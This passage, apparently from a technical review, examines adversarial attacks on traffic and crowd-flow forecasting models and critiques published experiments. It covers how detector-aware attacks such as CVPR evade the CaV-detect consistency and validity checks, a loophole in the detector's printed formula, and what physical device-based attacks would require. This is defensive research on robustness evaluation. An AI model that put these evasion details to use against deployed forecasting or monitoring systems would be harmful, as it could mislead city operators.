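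Placeholders can also misdirect the attack. In an untargeted attack that uses the recorded future, each placeholder produces an error of 60 mph. With squared error, this contributes 30 times as much to the gradient as an ordinary error of 2 mph, so much of the perturbation goes toward raising forecasts for readings that don't exist. The remedy is to leave missing values out of both the attack's loss and the final score.

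Liu, Liu and Jiang do not say how they handled missing readings. Their clean MAE of 6.35 for Graph WaveNet on METR-LA is high compared with the 4.0 in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, which tested the same architecture on a five-sensor stretch of that network. The higher error may come from counting placeholders for missing readings as real speeds, but the two figures also cover different sensors.

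Leaving out zeros can go wrong in two ways. If the software looks for zeros after z-score scaling, it misses the placeholders, which are now negative, and removes readings equal to the average. On a crowd-flow grid, a zero usually means that no taxi crossed the cell's border, so leaving out those cells would hide an attack that makes the model forecast a crowd in an empty district.

### What a report has to state

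The table lists the information needed to reproduce a test or compare it with another, and shows whether the two main studies provide it. Liu, Liu and Jiang have published their code, which may include some of the missing details.

| Item | Ali and colleagues | Liu, Liu and Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling of the data | Yes: counts divided by 1,000 and capped at 1 | Partly: speeds scaled to 0–1, top of the scale not given |
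| ε in vehicles or mph | Not directly, but it follows from the scaling | No |
| Inputs that may change | Yes: every count in the window | Yes: 10% of the sensors |
| Label or target in the attack's loss | Partly: a target state, not identified for the main comparison | Yes: the model's forecast plus noise, or the true speeds |
| Step size | For FGSM and i-FGSM, but not for PGD | Yes: 0.1 |
| Iterations | Yes: 1 for FGSM, 500 for the others | Yes: 5 |
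| Restarts | No | No |
| Clean error | Yes, as a plot | Yes |
| Damage at several budgets | Yes: five budgets and ε = 0 | Yes, for RMSE on PEMS-BAY |
| Unit of the reported error | No | Not explicitly, but the values fit mph |
| Random-noise baseline | No | No |
| Variation between repeated runs | No | Only for defended models |
| Treatment of missing readings | No | No |

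## Checking that the altered data could exist

A perturbation can stay within its budget and still produce data describing traffic that could not have happened. Ali and colleagues define two properties that genuine crowd-flow data have and attacked data often lack. Consistency means that a past reading has the same value in every history window that contains it. Validity means that the flow into a cell does not exceed the total flow out of the cells around it, and that the flow out of the cell does not exceed the total flow into those cells. An operator can check both properties without knowing anything about the forecasting model.

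### One reading in several versions

If each window holds six states, every state appears in six successive windows, first as the newest state and then five times as history. FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each window, so they can give the same reading up to six different values.

Suppose a cell has 250 arrivals between 8:00 and 8:30, and an attack can change each reading by up to 50 vehicles. In the first window that contains this reading, the attack raises it to 300. Half an hour later, the gradient for the same reading has the opposite sign, so the attack lowers it to 200 in the next window. An operator who kept the first window can compare the two and see that at least one of the figures is false.

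Let $x_s^{(t)}$ be the value that the window ending at time $t$ gives for interval $s$. Ali and colleagues add up all the contradictions between the current window and the $h$ windows before it:

$$\gamma_c = \sum_{k=1}^{h}\ \sum_{s=t-h}^{t-k} \left| x_s^{(t)} - x_s^{(t-k)} \right|$$

Any score above zero counts as an attack. The difference of 100 vehicles in the example adds 0.1 to the score. Altered data would almost never pass such a strict test by accident, because two neighbouring windows share 10,240 values. Even if each value independently had a 99.9% chance of receiving the same change in both windows, all of them would match in only about one in 28,000 pairs.

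The consistency check detects changes to past states, so it misses an attacker who falsifies each state once, as it arrives, and leaves it alone afterwards. Only an attacker who can tamper with the data between the system's memory and the model can change past states. The check therefore mostly tests whether an experiment gave the attacker an unrealistic kind of access.

### Arrivals that no cell sent

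For validity, Ali and colleagues count as neighbours the 24 other cells in the 5 × 5 block around a cell $p$. If $A(p)$ is this set, the two conditions are

$$\mathrm{in}(p) \le \sum_{q \in A(p)} \mathrm{out}(q), \qquad \mathrm{out}(p) \le \sum_{q \in A(p)} \mathrm{in}(q)$$

Suppose a cell on the outskirts has five arrivals, and 40 taxis leave the cells around it. With a budget of 50 vehicles, an attack could raise the arrivals to 55 and lower all the surrounding departures to zero. In the altered data, 55 taxis arrive from cells that no taxi left.

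To break the rule, the attack has to push a whole neighbourhood in the same direction. If it raised the departures of just two neighbours by 50 each, the 55 arrivals would be valid again. Random noise of the same size would rarely break the rule, because some of the 24 neighbours would almost always gain departures.

Genuine data can also break the rule, because a taxi may enter from outside the grid or cross more than two cells between GPS readings. But the cap at 1,000 movements cannot cause a false alarm, because a single neighbour at the cap is enough to account for the largest possible inflow.

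### CaV-detect and its 0%

Ali and colleagues combine the two checks in a detector called CaV-detect, which rejects any window that fails either one. The forecaster does not need to be retrained. They tested CaV-detect on an MLP, a T-GCN and an ST-ResNet, against attackers who did not know about it. It rejected 100% of the inputs altered by FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD, and at most 0.5% of genuine inputs. At 48 windows a day, a 0.5% rejection rate would mean a false alarm about every four days.

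The 0% comes entirely from the consistency check, which rejected every input from these attacks. The validity check alone accepted some of them, but fewer as the budget grew. Perturbations computed on the MLP passed the validity check more often than the others. Ali and colleagues suggest this is because the MLP is close to linear and a multiple of a valid input is also valid. They are right about multiples of the input, but a linear model's gradient depends on its weights, which need not look like a valid set of flows.

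The validity check also has a flaw in its printed formula. It computes how far each condition is exceeded, adds the two results, and only then sets negative values to zero:

$$\gamma_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big[\mathrm{in}(p) - \textstyle\sum \mathrm{out}(q)\big] + \big[\mathrm{out}(p) - \sum \mathrm{in}(q)\big]\Big)$$

In effect, this compares a cell's combined arrivals and departures with those of its neighbours, so slack in one condition can hide a breach of the other. In a district where every cell has 50 arrivals and 50 departures, an attack with a budget of 50 can raise all the arrivals to 100 and lower all the departures to zero. For a cell in the middle, the first bracket is then 100 − 0 = 100, which is a breach. The second is 0 − 2,400, so the sum is −2,300 and the score is zero. The sum is the same as before the attack, because each cell still has 100 movements in total.

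Setting any negative bracket to zero before adding the brackets would fix this. If the code follows the printed formula, the corrected check would reject at least as many attacked inputs as the published one, and possibly more genuine inputs. The acceptance rates below would then be too high for any attack that exploits the gap.

### Why the first detector-aware attack failed

An attacker who knows about CaV-detect can try to fool the forecaster and the detector together. Ali and colleagues first had him minimise the distance to his target plus a penalty,

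$$\lambda\,(\gamma_c + \gamma_v), \qquad \lambda = 10^{10}$$

They found that this attack could not change the forecasts much, but gave no figures. They blamed the strictness of the checks, which they said leads to contradictory gradients.

The size of the penalty is at least as likely a cause. FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the total gradient. Suppose the forecast loss has a derivative of −0.2 with respect to a past reading, so the attacker wants to raise that reading. At the start there is no contradiction and software usually gives the penalty a derivative of zero, so the first step raises the reading. The reading now differs from its earlier version, so the penalty contributes at least $+10^{10}$ to the derivative and the next step lowers the reading again. The steps keep alternating regardless of the forecaster, and after 500 steps of equal size the reading is back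 where it started.

In later experiments in the same paper, a modified PGD attack with the same limit on each input value produced inputs that mostly passed both checks and still moved the forecasts towards the target. The first attack could have produced similar inputs but did not, so its failure is weak evidence that CaV-detect is strong.

Failures like this are common in tests of defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 published defences for classifiers, nearly all of which had already faced attacks designed for them. They broke all 13, at least in part, mostly with simpler attacks than the original ones. They advise testers to avoid extra loss terms unless necessary, and to choose a loss that is easy to optimise and whose higher values correspond to stronger attacks. They also warn that no single attack would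 have worked on every defence.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) addresses this kind of combined objective. Its attack takes each step on one of the two objectives, instead of adding a weighted detector term to the model's loss, and adjusts the gradients so that progress on one objective interferes less with the other. The attack reduced the accuracy of four defended classifiers to 0% while their detectors caught none of the altered inputs.

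For traffic data, a tester can often do without the penalty. Using the same perturbation for a reading in every window that contains it guarantees consistency. The validity conditions are linear inequalities, so PGD's projection step could move the input to the nearest valid one. This would be slower, because each step would require solving a small optimisation problem, but it would not depend on a well-chosen $\lambda$.

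### Attacks that pass both checks

The modified attacks of Ali and colleagues add the same perturbation to every state in the window. If the perturbation also stays the same from one window to the next, a past reading keeps its value, and the consistency check accepts every input. The attacks still use the $10^{10}$ penalty for invalid inputs. CaV-detect accepted about 80 to 100% of their inputs in most settings.

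FGSM was the exception, with the acceptance rate of its inputs falling to 0% on T-GCN and ST-ResNet at ε = 0.1. Ali and colleagues attribute this to gradients that become imprecise over a large step. If the attack starts from genuine data, a more specific reason is that the penalty's gradient is zero there, because a valid input and the inputs close to it all have a validity score of zero. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at that starting point, so the validity check has no effect on its perturbation. The iterative attacks recompute the gradient at each step, so they can correct a perturbation after it breaks a rule.

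Their own attack needs no penalty. The preprint calls it CVPR, for "consistent, valid and physically realizable", and Ali and colleagues shortened the name to CVP in the journal version of 2024. It chooses only the change in inflow, $\delta_{\mathrm{in}}$, and derives the change in outflow from it:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{out}}(q) = \sum_{p \in A(q)} w_{p \to q}\ \delta_{\mathrm{in}}(p), \qquad \sum_{q} w_{p \to q} = 1$$

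The share $w_{p \to q}$ is the fraction of cell $p$'s additional arrivals that the attack takes from cell $q$. The shares start equal, so 100 additional arrivals in one cell add about four departures to each of its 24 neighbours. The attack then adjusts the inflows and the shares using the signs of their gradients.

| Attack | Accepted by the consistency check | Accepted by both checks |
|---|---|---|
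| Standard FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive iterative FGSM and PGD | 100% | about 80–100% |
| Adaptive FGSM | 100% | 0% on T-GCN and ST-ResNet at ε = 0.1, higher elsewhere |
| CVPR | 100% | over 99.7% |

The few rejected CVPR inputs need not be failures of the attack, since the detector also rejects up to 0.5% of genuine inputs.

Compared with attacks that did not account for the detector, CVPR appeared to be the weakest method and PGD the strongest. Once all the attacks had to pass the checks, CVPR reached lower adversarial losses than the others on T-GCN, the most robust architecture in this test. On the ST-ResNet with two residual units, it did about as well as PGD at ε = 0.1. CVPR also lowered the loss faster than the penalised attacks, which supports the advice to build a constraint into the attack instead of penalising violations.

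Part of CVPR's advantage may come from a larger perturbation budget. The printed algorithm limits the change in inflow to ε but does not limit the change in outflow derived from it. If 24 cells each gain 100 arrivals and take them all from the same neighbour, that neighbour's departures rise by 2,400. A fair comparison would limit both changes.

The consistency check can also detect the start of an attack. Suppose the forecaster has received genuine data all morning and the attacker adds his constant perturbation to the whole window at noon. That window now contains altered versions of five states that the detector has already seen, so the check raises an alarm. To avoid this, he must alter only the newest state at noon, the newest two half an hour later, and so on, until he controls the whole window after two and a half hours. An experiment that perturbs every window of the test data leaves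 out this transition.

### One perturbation per reading

A constant perturbation is much more restrictive than consistency requires. The same reading must change by the same amount in every window, but different readings can change by different amounts. Su and colleagues use this looser rule. They also limit each change to 10% of the reading, so a value of 250 can change by at most 25 and a zero cannot change.

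The attacker can choose far more values under some rules than under others. The 48 windows of one day on the Beijing grid cover 53 states. In an ordinary attack, the attacker chooses 12,288 changes for each window, or 589,824 in total. With one perturbation per reading, the attacker chooses 108,544 values, and with a constant perturbation only 2,048. The constant attacks on CaV-detect may therefore considerably underestimate what a consistent attacker can do.

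Su and colleagues compute the change to a reading from all the windows that contain it. If $v_t$ is the reading at time $t$, the gradient is

$$g_t = \sum_{i:\, v_t \in x_i} \nabla_{v_t} L\big(F(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a window, $\delta_i$ its current perturbation and $y_i$ the true future. The attack, MI-TGAM, combines the signs of these gradients with momentum, a running average that steadies the direction of the steps. On data from electricity transformers, a single iteration did nearly as much damage as 15, which suggests that combining the windows mattered more than iterating.

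They tested the cost of consistency on TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, with road-occupancy data. The table gives the rise in its mean squared error:

| Attack | Separate perturbation for each window | One perturbation per reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| Iterative FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| MI-TGAM | not applicable | 15.5% |

FGSM nearly doubles the error when consistency is ignored, but the best attack under the consistency rule raises it by 15.5%. The much smaller figures for FGSM and PGD under the rule exaggerate its effect, because these attacks were not designed for it. As described earlier, Su and colleagues picked one of the conflicting perturbations at random for each reading. The true worst case may be higher than 15.5%, since that is only the largest increase one method found.

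The next table shows the rise in mean squared error, averaged over four forecasters. "Known" means the attacker computed the perturbation on the forecaster under attack, and "transferred" means the attacker computed it on a different one.

| Data | PGD, known | PGD, transferred | MI-TGAM, known | MI-TGAM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 4.6% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
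| Electricity consumption | 5.4% | 2.7% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Road occupancy | 1.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

PGD almost stops working on the road data. When Su and colleagues computed the perturbation on TimesNet and applied it to the other three forecasters, their average error fell by 1%. SegRNN, a recurrent forecaster, was the only model whose error fell. It dropped by 0.8% when PGD attacked SegRNN directly and by 3.4% when the perturbation came from TimesNet.

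SegRNN's results look more like a problem with the baseline than an attack that helps the model. SegRNN's error was 0.694 without an attack and 0.668 under another method, which searches by Bayesian optimisation instead of gradients. It was 0.668 whichever forecaster that method used for its search. The same method changed the other three forecasters' errors by at most 0.4%, so it apparently did almost nothing and something else lowered SegRNN's error, perhaps a small difference in how Su and colleagues measured the clean value. Relative to 0.668, direct PGD raised SegRNN's error by 3.0%, close to the 2.8 to 3.6% increases for the other three. A random-noise baseline would help to settle the question.

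MI-TGAM produces a consistent record, but nobody could run it live, so it can serve only as a stress test on past data. Each window has 96 readings and its forecast covers the next 96, so the change to one reading depends on data from up to 191 time steps later. By then, the model has already used that reading in its forecasts.

### What validity leaves out

Data that satisfy both conditions of validity can still be impossible. Suppose that 100 taxis leave one cell, and the data show 100 arrivals in each of the 24 cells around it. Each cell passes the check on its own, because 100 taxis did leave a neighbouring cell, but together the cells have 2,400 arrivals from 100 departures. Comparing the city-wide totals would reveal the error, because each movement adds one arrival and one departure, apart from traffic across the edge of the grid.

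Another check is to compare each cell's arrivals and departures over time. CVPR keeps the city-wide totals of the two roughly equal, but it can add 100 arrivals and only 40 departures to the same cell. If the perturbation stays constant, that cell gains 60 taxis every half hour, or 2,880 in a day. The Beijing fleet has about 34,000 taxis, so an operator who tracked the running total would soon become suspicious.

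Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, measured how much a conservation law limits an attacker. They worked with six years of pedestrian counts from Melbourne, where counters cover only 1.18% of the walkable street segments. Their model estimates the flow on every segment and corrects itself with each new count. At every junction, the people arriving along the streets minus the people leaving along them must equal the net flow $s$ into buildings, transit stops and car parks, which is negative when more people come out of these places than go in:

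$$\sum_{\text{arriving}} \phi_e - \sum_{\text{leaving}} \phi_e = s$$

The model has to estimate $s$, with a limit on how large $s$ can be. Without this limit, the model could fit any false count by adding people who had supposedly just come out of a building.

The detector raises an alarm when the counts differ too much from the model's prediction or the estimated flows violate conservation by too much. Its threshold comes from data assumed to be free of attacks and adapts as pedestrian habits change. Allowing some deviation is more practical than rejecting every score above zero, but an attacker with access to that earlier data could corrupt the threshold.

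They then gave an attacker full knowledge of the model and the threshold. The attacker used projected gradient ascent to distort the estimated flows as much as possible without triggering an alarm. Adding the conservation term reduced the worst distortion they found by 54% when the attacker controlled one counter, but by only 19% when it controlled a third of the counters. The reduction was just 9% when they replaced the street network with a graph based on distance, so the benefit depends on a correct map of where people can walk.

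These percentages compare two searches, both of which may have missed the worst case, so Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues call the reduction an estimate, not a guarantee. If the conservation term makes the attacker's problem harder to optimise, as the large penalty did for CaV-detect, the reduction will look larger than it is.

Speeds have no such law, because 60 mph on one road does not have to come from anywhere. For road sensors, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* therefore replaces the ε limit with two other requirements. A false reading must lie within the sensor's range, and it must fit the readings nearby and just before it. The paper measures the fit over time by

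$$\left| z_t - 2z_{t-1} + z_{t-2} \right|$$

A steady slowdown from 60 to 55 to 50 mph scores 0, while a dip from 60 to 30 and back to 60 scores 60. Breaking these conditions doesn't prove that the data is invalid, since real speeds can also change abruptly. The conditions also permit large changes, including false readings that resemble a real traffic jam.

### Adding real devices to the street

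In a physical attack, the attacker has to send additional devices through the city because he cannot edit the data. He can therefore only raise counts, so each change must lie between 0 and ε. Ali and colleagues tested PGD and CVPR with budgets of 500 to 15,000 devices and 20 iterations. They conclude that a physical attack would require an impractically large number of devices, especially with CaV-detect in place.

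Their measurements only weakly support this. They report that the adversarial losses were notably smaller than in the digital attacks, and take this as a sign that the physical attacks were harder. By their own definition, however, a smaller loss means that the forecast came closer to the attacker's target. Either the physical attacks worked better, which would be odd because the attacker had fewer options, or the two experiments are not comparable. The limit of 20 iterations is also hard to justify. They present it as a limit on queries, but their attacker has the model's weights and could run a copy any number of times.

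With small device budgets, PGD came closer to the target than CVPR, but more of its inputs were invalid. In a physical attack, this matters because the attacker cannot produce invalid inputs by moving devices, not because they would be detected. Devices that really cross from one cell to another produce a departure for every arrival, and the system records each state only once, so their counts automatically pass the consistency check and normally pass the validity check too. PGD's lower losses therefore come partly from attacks that could not happen.

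The conclusion is still plausible for city-wide goals. Adding 100 arrivals to all 1,024 cells takes 102,400 border crossings every half hour. If each device crosses a border ten times in that period, and the GPS readings capture every crossing, the attacker needs 10,240 devices, almost a third of the number of taxis in the dataset. Adding 100 arrivals to just one cell would take only 20 devices, because a device that goes back and forth across one border ten times enters the cell five times. That is about a fifth of the number on the German artist's handcart.

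## Comparing architectures on crowd-flow data

Ali and colleagues compared how vulnerable three architectures are to attack, using the Beijing taxi data: MLP-5, a multilayer perceptron with five hidden layers; ST-ResNet-2, an ST-ResNet with two residual units; and T-GCN-(5,5), a T-GCN that passes five-dimensional messages between cells with five neighbours each.

### The set-up

All three models received the same six half-hourly states and forecast the next one, so ST-ResNet was tested without its daily and weekly history. The full model may be harder to attack because it also uses readings from last week, which an attacker who started this morning could not have altered.

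The attacks are targeted, and the attacker knows the model's weights. Perturbation budgets range from 10 to 100 vehicles per count (ε = 0.01 to 0.1). FGSM takes one step, while iterative FGSM (i-FGSM), PGD and CVPR take 500.

Ali and colleagues ran the attacks in two forms. The ordinary form perturbs each state in the window separately. The adaptive form adds the same perturbation to every state and penalises impossible flows, to evade their detector, CaV-detect. Their dataset, TaxiBJ-16, is probably the last of the four TaxiBJ periods.

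### The ranking depends on the attack

Most of the results appear only in plots, so the table gives the order of the models and not the size of the gaps.

| | Error on unaltered data | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive attacks | Unlimited budget (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-ResNet-2 | Generally lowest | Easiest to steer | As hard to steer as MLP-5, or harder | Closest to the targets |
| MLP-5 | Higher | In between | Easiest, or tied with ST-ResNet-2 | Furthest from the targets |
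| T-GCN-(5,5) | Higher | Hardest to steer | Hardest to steer | In between |

Larger budgets generally brought the forecasts closer to the target, and PGD was the strongest of the ordinary attacks. T-GCN was the most resistant model in both forms of the test, but the relative ranking of ST-ResNet-2 and MLP-5 depended on the form.

The paper's definition of the adversarial loss can't be right as printed, because it would mean that every model becomes more robust as the attacker's budget grows. The definition is reversed, and a reader who follows it will also get this order backwards, with ST-ResNet-2 as the most robust model under ordinary attacks and T-GCN as the least.

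The text gives adversarial losses only for adaptive attacks on ST-ResNet-2. They were about 100 for PGD and CVPR, and up to about 145 for FGSM and i-FGSM. These losses are squared distances, so PGD ended about 17% closer to the target than FGSM and i-FGSM. The share of the distance to the target that each attack covered depends on the loss before the attack. If that loss was 150, PGD would have covered 18% and i-FGSM 2%, but if it was 400, PGD would have covered 50% and i-FGSM 40%.

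Differences in the models' starting distances from the target could also distort their ranking. By the triangle inequality, the starting distances of two models with root-mean-square errors of 17 and 25 vehicles differ by at most 42 vehicles. This difference hardly matters if the target is several hundred vehicles away. But if the published losses are averages in original units, a loss of 145 is a distance of only 12 vehicles per count, and ordinary differences in accuracy could explain much of the ranking.

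### How a constant perturbation changes the order

Ali and colleagues do not explain why ST-ResNet-2 did relatively better under adaptive attacks. A likely reason is that a constant perturbation cannot exploit a model's use of trends.

A forecaster that continues the latest trend predicts $2x^t - x^{t-1}$. If an attacker can change each count by 50 vehicles, an ordinary attack raises the latest count and lowers the one before, which shifts the forecast by 150. An adaptive attack has to change both counts the same way, so it shifts the forecast by 100 − 50 = 50. For a forecaster that averages the last two counts, the shift is 50 under either attack. The trend forecaster therefore looks three times as fragile as the averaging one under the ordinary attack, but equally robust under the adaptive attack.

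More generally, if a linear forecaster gives weights $w_k$ to successive counts from one cell, the largest shifts are

$$\varepsilon\sum_k |w_k| \quad\text{(ordinary)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\,\Big|\sum_k w_k\Big| \quad\text{(constant)}$$

If a linear forecaster uses only a cell's own history and correctly continues a steady flow, its weights sum to 1, so a constant perturbation of ε shifts its forecast by exactly ε. Linear models that continue a steady flow correctly can therefore differ in their response to this perturbation only through how they use other cells.

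If ST-ResNet-2 is more accurate partly because it follows trends, ordinary attacks would steer it easily but adaptive ones would not. A tester could check this by counting how often the gradient changes sign between successive states of the same cell. An attacker who is consistent but changes each reading by a different amount can still create false trends, so the ranking under adaptive attacks might not hold against such an attacker.

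### Is the most accurate model the easiest to attack?

Ali and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because ST-ResNet-2 was the most accurate model and the easiest to steer with ordinary attacks. Under adaptive attacks, however, ST-ResNet-2 was at least as robust as the less accurate MLP-5, which is evidence against a general trade-off. Three architectures are also very few for detecting such a relationship.

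A later comparison shows how little clean accuracy can reveal. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* attacked five graph-based models on road-sensor data. One of its datasets, PeMS-D4, contains vehicle counts, which makes it the closest of the three to crowd flows. The table gives the mean absolute error on the five targeted sensors, in vehicles per five minutes:

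| Model | No attack | Norm-limited PGD | Physics-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 6.2 | 28.4 | 61.5 |
| STGCN | 7.1 | 90.5 | 64.8 |
| DCRNN | 6.2 | 152.7 | 102.5 |
| STTN | 6.5 | 35.6 | 36.9 |
| STAGGCN | 6.3 | 85.1 | 137.2 |

Graph WaveNet and DCRNN, the recurrent model of Li and colleagues, had the same error on unaltered data, but PGD raised DCRNN's error to more than five times Graph WaveNet's. DCRNN did worst under PGD, but the ranking again changed with the attack. STAGGCN, which uses attention to weigh readings from different places and times, did worst under the physics-aware attack.

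DCRNN's result also makes it unlikely that T-GCN resisted the attacks well simply because it is a recurrent graph model, since DCRNN is one too. But DCRNN forecasts 12 steps and feeds each forecast into the next, so an early error can grow, whereas the T-GCN in the Beijing test forecasts a single step.

Some of the damage in this comparison may come from forecasts that no operator would accept. On METR-LA, the physics-aware attack raised STAGGCN's error to 105 mph. If the true speeds were at most 70 mph, an error that large requires a forecast below −35 or above 105 mph. Limiting forecasts to between 0 and 70 mph would keep every error at 70 mph or less and might change the ranking. A tester should apply the same limits to every model's output before comparing the models.

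### Why FGSM got weaker on the perceptron

On MLP-5, the adversarial loss of the ordinary FGSM attack rose slightly as ε grew. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the gradient becoming imprecise over a larger step. But they also suppose that this model is mostly linear, and a linear model's forecast has the same derivatives everywhere. The loss can still rise in a linear model because a single step can overshoot the target.

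For a linear model, the whole curve has a simple form. Let $r = F(x) - y_{\text{target}}$ be the initial distance from the target in each cell, $J$ the Jacobian of the forecast, and $d = -\mathrm{sign}(J^\top r)$ the direction of the FGSM step. If no input reaches a limit, the loss is

$$L(\varepsilon) = \|r\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\|J^\top r\|_1 + \varepsilon^2\,\|Jd\|^2$$

This is a parabola. The loss falls until

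$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\|J^\top r\|_1}{\|Jd\|^2}$$

and then rises, and at $2\varepsilon^*$ it is back where it started. Since $d$ does not depend on the budget, the average over many windows is a parabola as well.

The published curve has six points, at ε = 0 and five attack budgets. Three of them determine a parabola, and the other three can test it. The size of the rise provides another test. If the loss was lowest at ε = 0.01, where it had fallen by $D$, then at ε = 0.1 a parabola would be $81D$ above its minimum. A slight rise over this range therefore fits a linear model only if $D$ is tiny, meaning that FGSM barely worked at any budget. If the loss fell a lot at first and then rose slightly, overshoot in a linear model cannot fully explain the curve, and curvature in the network or inputs that had reached their limits must have contributed.

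Ali and colleagues also point out that i-FGSM was much stronger than FGSM. This doesn't show whether FGSM's step was too long or its gradient became inaccurate, because i-FGSM corrects both problems. By recomputing the gradient after each small step, it updates derivatives that have changed and reverses direction once the forecast passes the target. A direct test is to compare the forecasts after applying a quarter, a half and three quarters of the FGSM perturbation. If the forecasts change in a straight line and pass the target, the step was too long, but if the line bends, the gradient had become inaccurate.

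FGSM also did comparatively badly in *FABLE* (2025), which tested targeted attacks on weather models. It ranked first in only one of 20 combinations of dataset and measure, although some of the measures assess the size or realism of the perturbation rather than the distance to the target.

### How much of T-GCN's lead is real

T-GCN's lead may partly reflect how hard it is to find a good attack on it. On the MLPs, all the standard adaptive attacks did about equally well. On T-GCN, PGD beat i-FGSM by a large margin and CVPR clearly beat PGD, though CVPR may have had a larger effective budget. Since each better search method found a noticeably better perturbation on T-GCN, there may well be even better ones that none of them found. A fair ranking would use the lowest loss that any attack achieved on each model under the same constraints.

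T-GCN could have a real advantage because each forecast depends on few cells. With five neighbours per cell and the two graph layers of the original design, that is at most 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 cells. A forecast from ST-ResNet-2, with the original filters and layers per unit, depends on a 13 by 13 square of 169 cells, and one from MLP-5 depends on all 1,024. Each cell contributes 12 numbers to the input window, so an attacker can influence a single forecast through at most 372 inputs in T-GCN, 2,028 in ST-ResNet-2 and 12,288 in MLP-5.

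This order matches the adaptive results, but under ordinary attacks MLP-5 was harder to steer than ST-ResNet-2, so reach can be only part of the explanation. A model can also use many inputs without being sensitive to them. For example, a forecast that averages all 12,288 inputs changes by no more than ε when each input changes by at most ε.

Comparing T-GCNs that differ only in their number of neighbours would be a straightforward test of this. If reach matters, those with fewer neighbours should be harder to steer. Ali and colleagues trained T-GCNs with 1, 3, 5 and 10 neighbours, but all the examples in their discussion of robustness have five.

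### Depth, message size and history length

Adding layers had opposite effects on two of the architectures. Under adaptive attacks, the MLP with ten hidden layers was more robust than those with three or five. Among the ST-ResNets, the one with a single residual unit was the most robust and the one with three was the least. T-GCN showed no clear pattern, though the model with five-dimensional messages was typically more robust than those with one or ten.

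Ali and colleagues explain the MLP result with an earlier finding that more complex fake-news detectors are slightly more robust. For ST-ResNet, they cite work on the vulnerability of a network's inner layers. Each explanation is possible, but together they could account for almost any result, since one implies that depth improves robustness and the other that depth reduces it. A more specific explanation for ST-ResNet is the number of input cells that can affect each cell's forecast. With the original layers, this number is 81 for one residual unit, 169 for two and 289 for three. It cannot explain the difference between the MLPs, because even the shallowest one uses the whole grid.

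The random initial weights may also explain part of the differences. For T-GCN, the middle message size came out best, an irregular result that one might see if message size had no effect.

They also retrained the models with history lengths from 2 to 20 and attacked them with ε = 0.1. The longest window has 43,008 values, seven times as many as the shortest. Even so, models with a longer history were typically slightly more robust. Ali and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and attribute it to a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because a longer history also made the models slightly less accurate.

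The result is less surprising for a model that averages its inputs, because more inputs help the attacker only if they increase the model's total sensitivity. The effect found in Beijing is not a general rule, however. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested pretrained forecasters, letting the attacker alter half of each window, a longer window made PGD several times more damaging.

### When a model cannot produce the target

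In the test with an unlimited budget (ε = 1), ST-ResNet-2 came closest to the two target states and MLP-5 stayed furthest from them. Ali and colleagues say this explains why ST-ResNet is less robust than T-GCN, because a model that can produce more outputs is easier to steer. By this reasoning MLP-5 should have been the most robust, but it was less robust than T-GCN under both ordinary and adaptive attacks.

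The two results are compatible if the ranking depends on the budget. MLP-5 ended closer to the target than T-GCN at ε = 0.1, but T-GCN ended closer at ε = 1. If the targets were comparable, the two loss curves cross between those budgets. In that case, MLP-5's predictions move easily toward the target at first but soon stop getting closer as the budget grows, which a test that stops at ε = 0.1 does not show.

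Ali and colleagues attribute the limited outputs to the similarity of the states in the training data. The structure of an MLP could have the same effect. If its last hidden layer has activations $a$ and its output layer is linear, every forecast has the form

$$F = Wa + b$$

With 100 units in that layer, the forecasts lie in a 100-dimensional slice of a space with 2,048 dimensions, and most target states are outside it. Solving the least-squares problem

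$$\min_a \|Wa + b - y_{\text{target}}\|^2$$

gives a distance to the target that no attack can beat, however large its budget. Computing this takes seconds, and a tester should report it next to the adversarial loss. T-GCN-(5,5) does not have this bottleneck if it computes each cell's two flows from five values held for that cell. The same is true of ST-ResNet if it keeps the original 64 channels before its last layer.

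MLP-5 also, oddly, gave nearly the same output for both targets. It forecasts the recorded data well, so its outputs for a quiet night and a rush hour must differ. With ε = 1, the attacker may use any recorded window as the input. If the model's forecast for one of these windows is closer to a target than PGD's result, PGD failed to find a better input. This can happen if large early steps switch off most of the hidden units. The gradient is then close to zero, and the forecast barely changes, whatever the target is.

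Ali and colleagues found further signs of limited outputs in maps of the inflow predicted under adaptive attacks, which tried to raise the inflow as far as possible. The attacked maps mostly resembled the clean ones, as expected from any model when the changes are moderate. For example, if the clean forecasts have a standard deviation of 200 vehicles across the city and the attack adds uncorrelated changes with a standard deviation of 50, the correlation between the two maps is still 0.97.

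The exceptions are more interesting. For FGSM and CVPR on MLP-5, the attacked map was *negatively* correlated with the clean one. If $u$ is the change in each cell's forecast, a negative correlation requires

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) + \mathrm{Cov}(F, u) < 0$$

which is possible only if the standard deviation of $u$ is larger than that of $F$. The attack therefore changed the forecasts by amounts that varied more from cell to cell than the original forecasts did. MLP-5 looks sensitive but inflexible: a budget of 100 vehicles per count can move its forecasts a long way, but perhaps only in a few patterns.

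A targeted loss can make a model look robust when its forecast moves a lot but doesn't get near the target. An untargeted attack on the same three models would show how far their forecasts can move in any direction, and MLP-5 might then turn out to be the most fragile.

### Robustness plots in papers on new architectures

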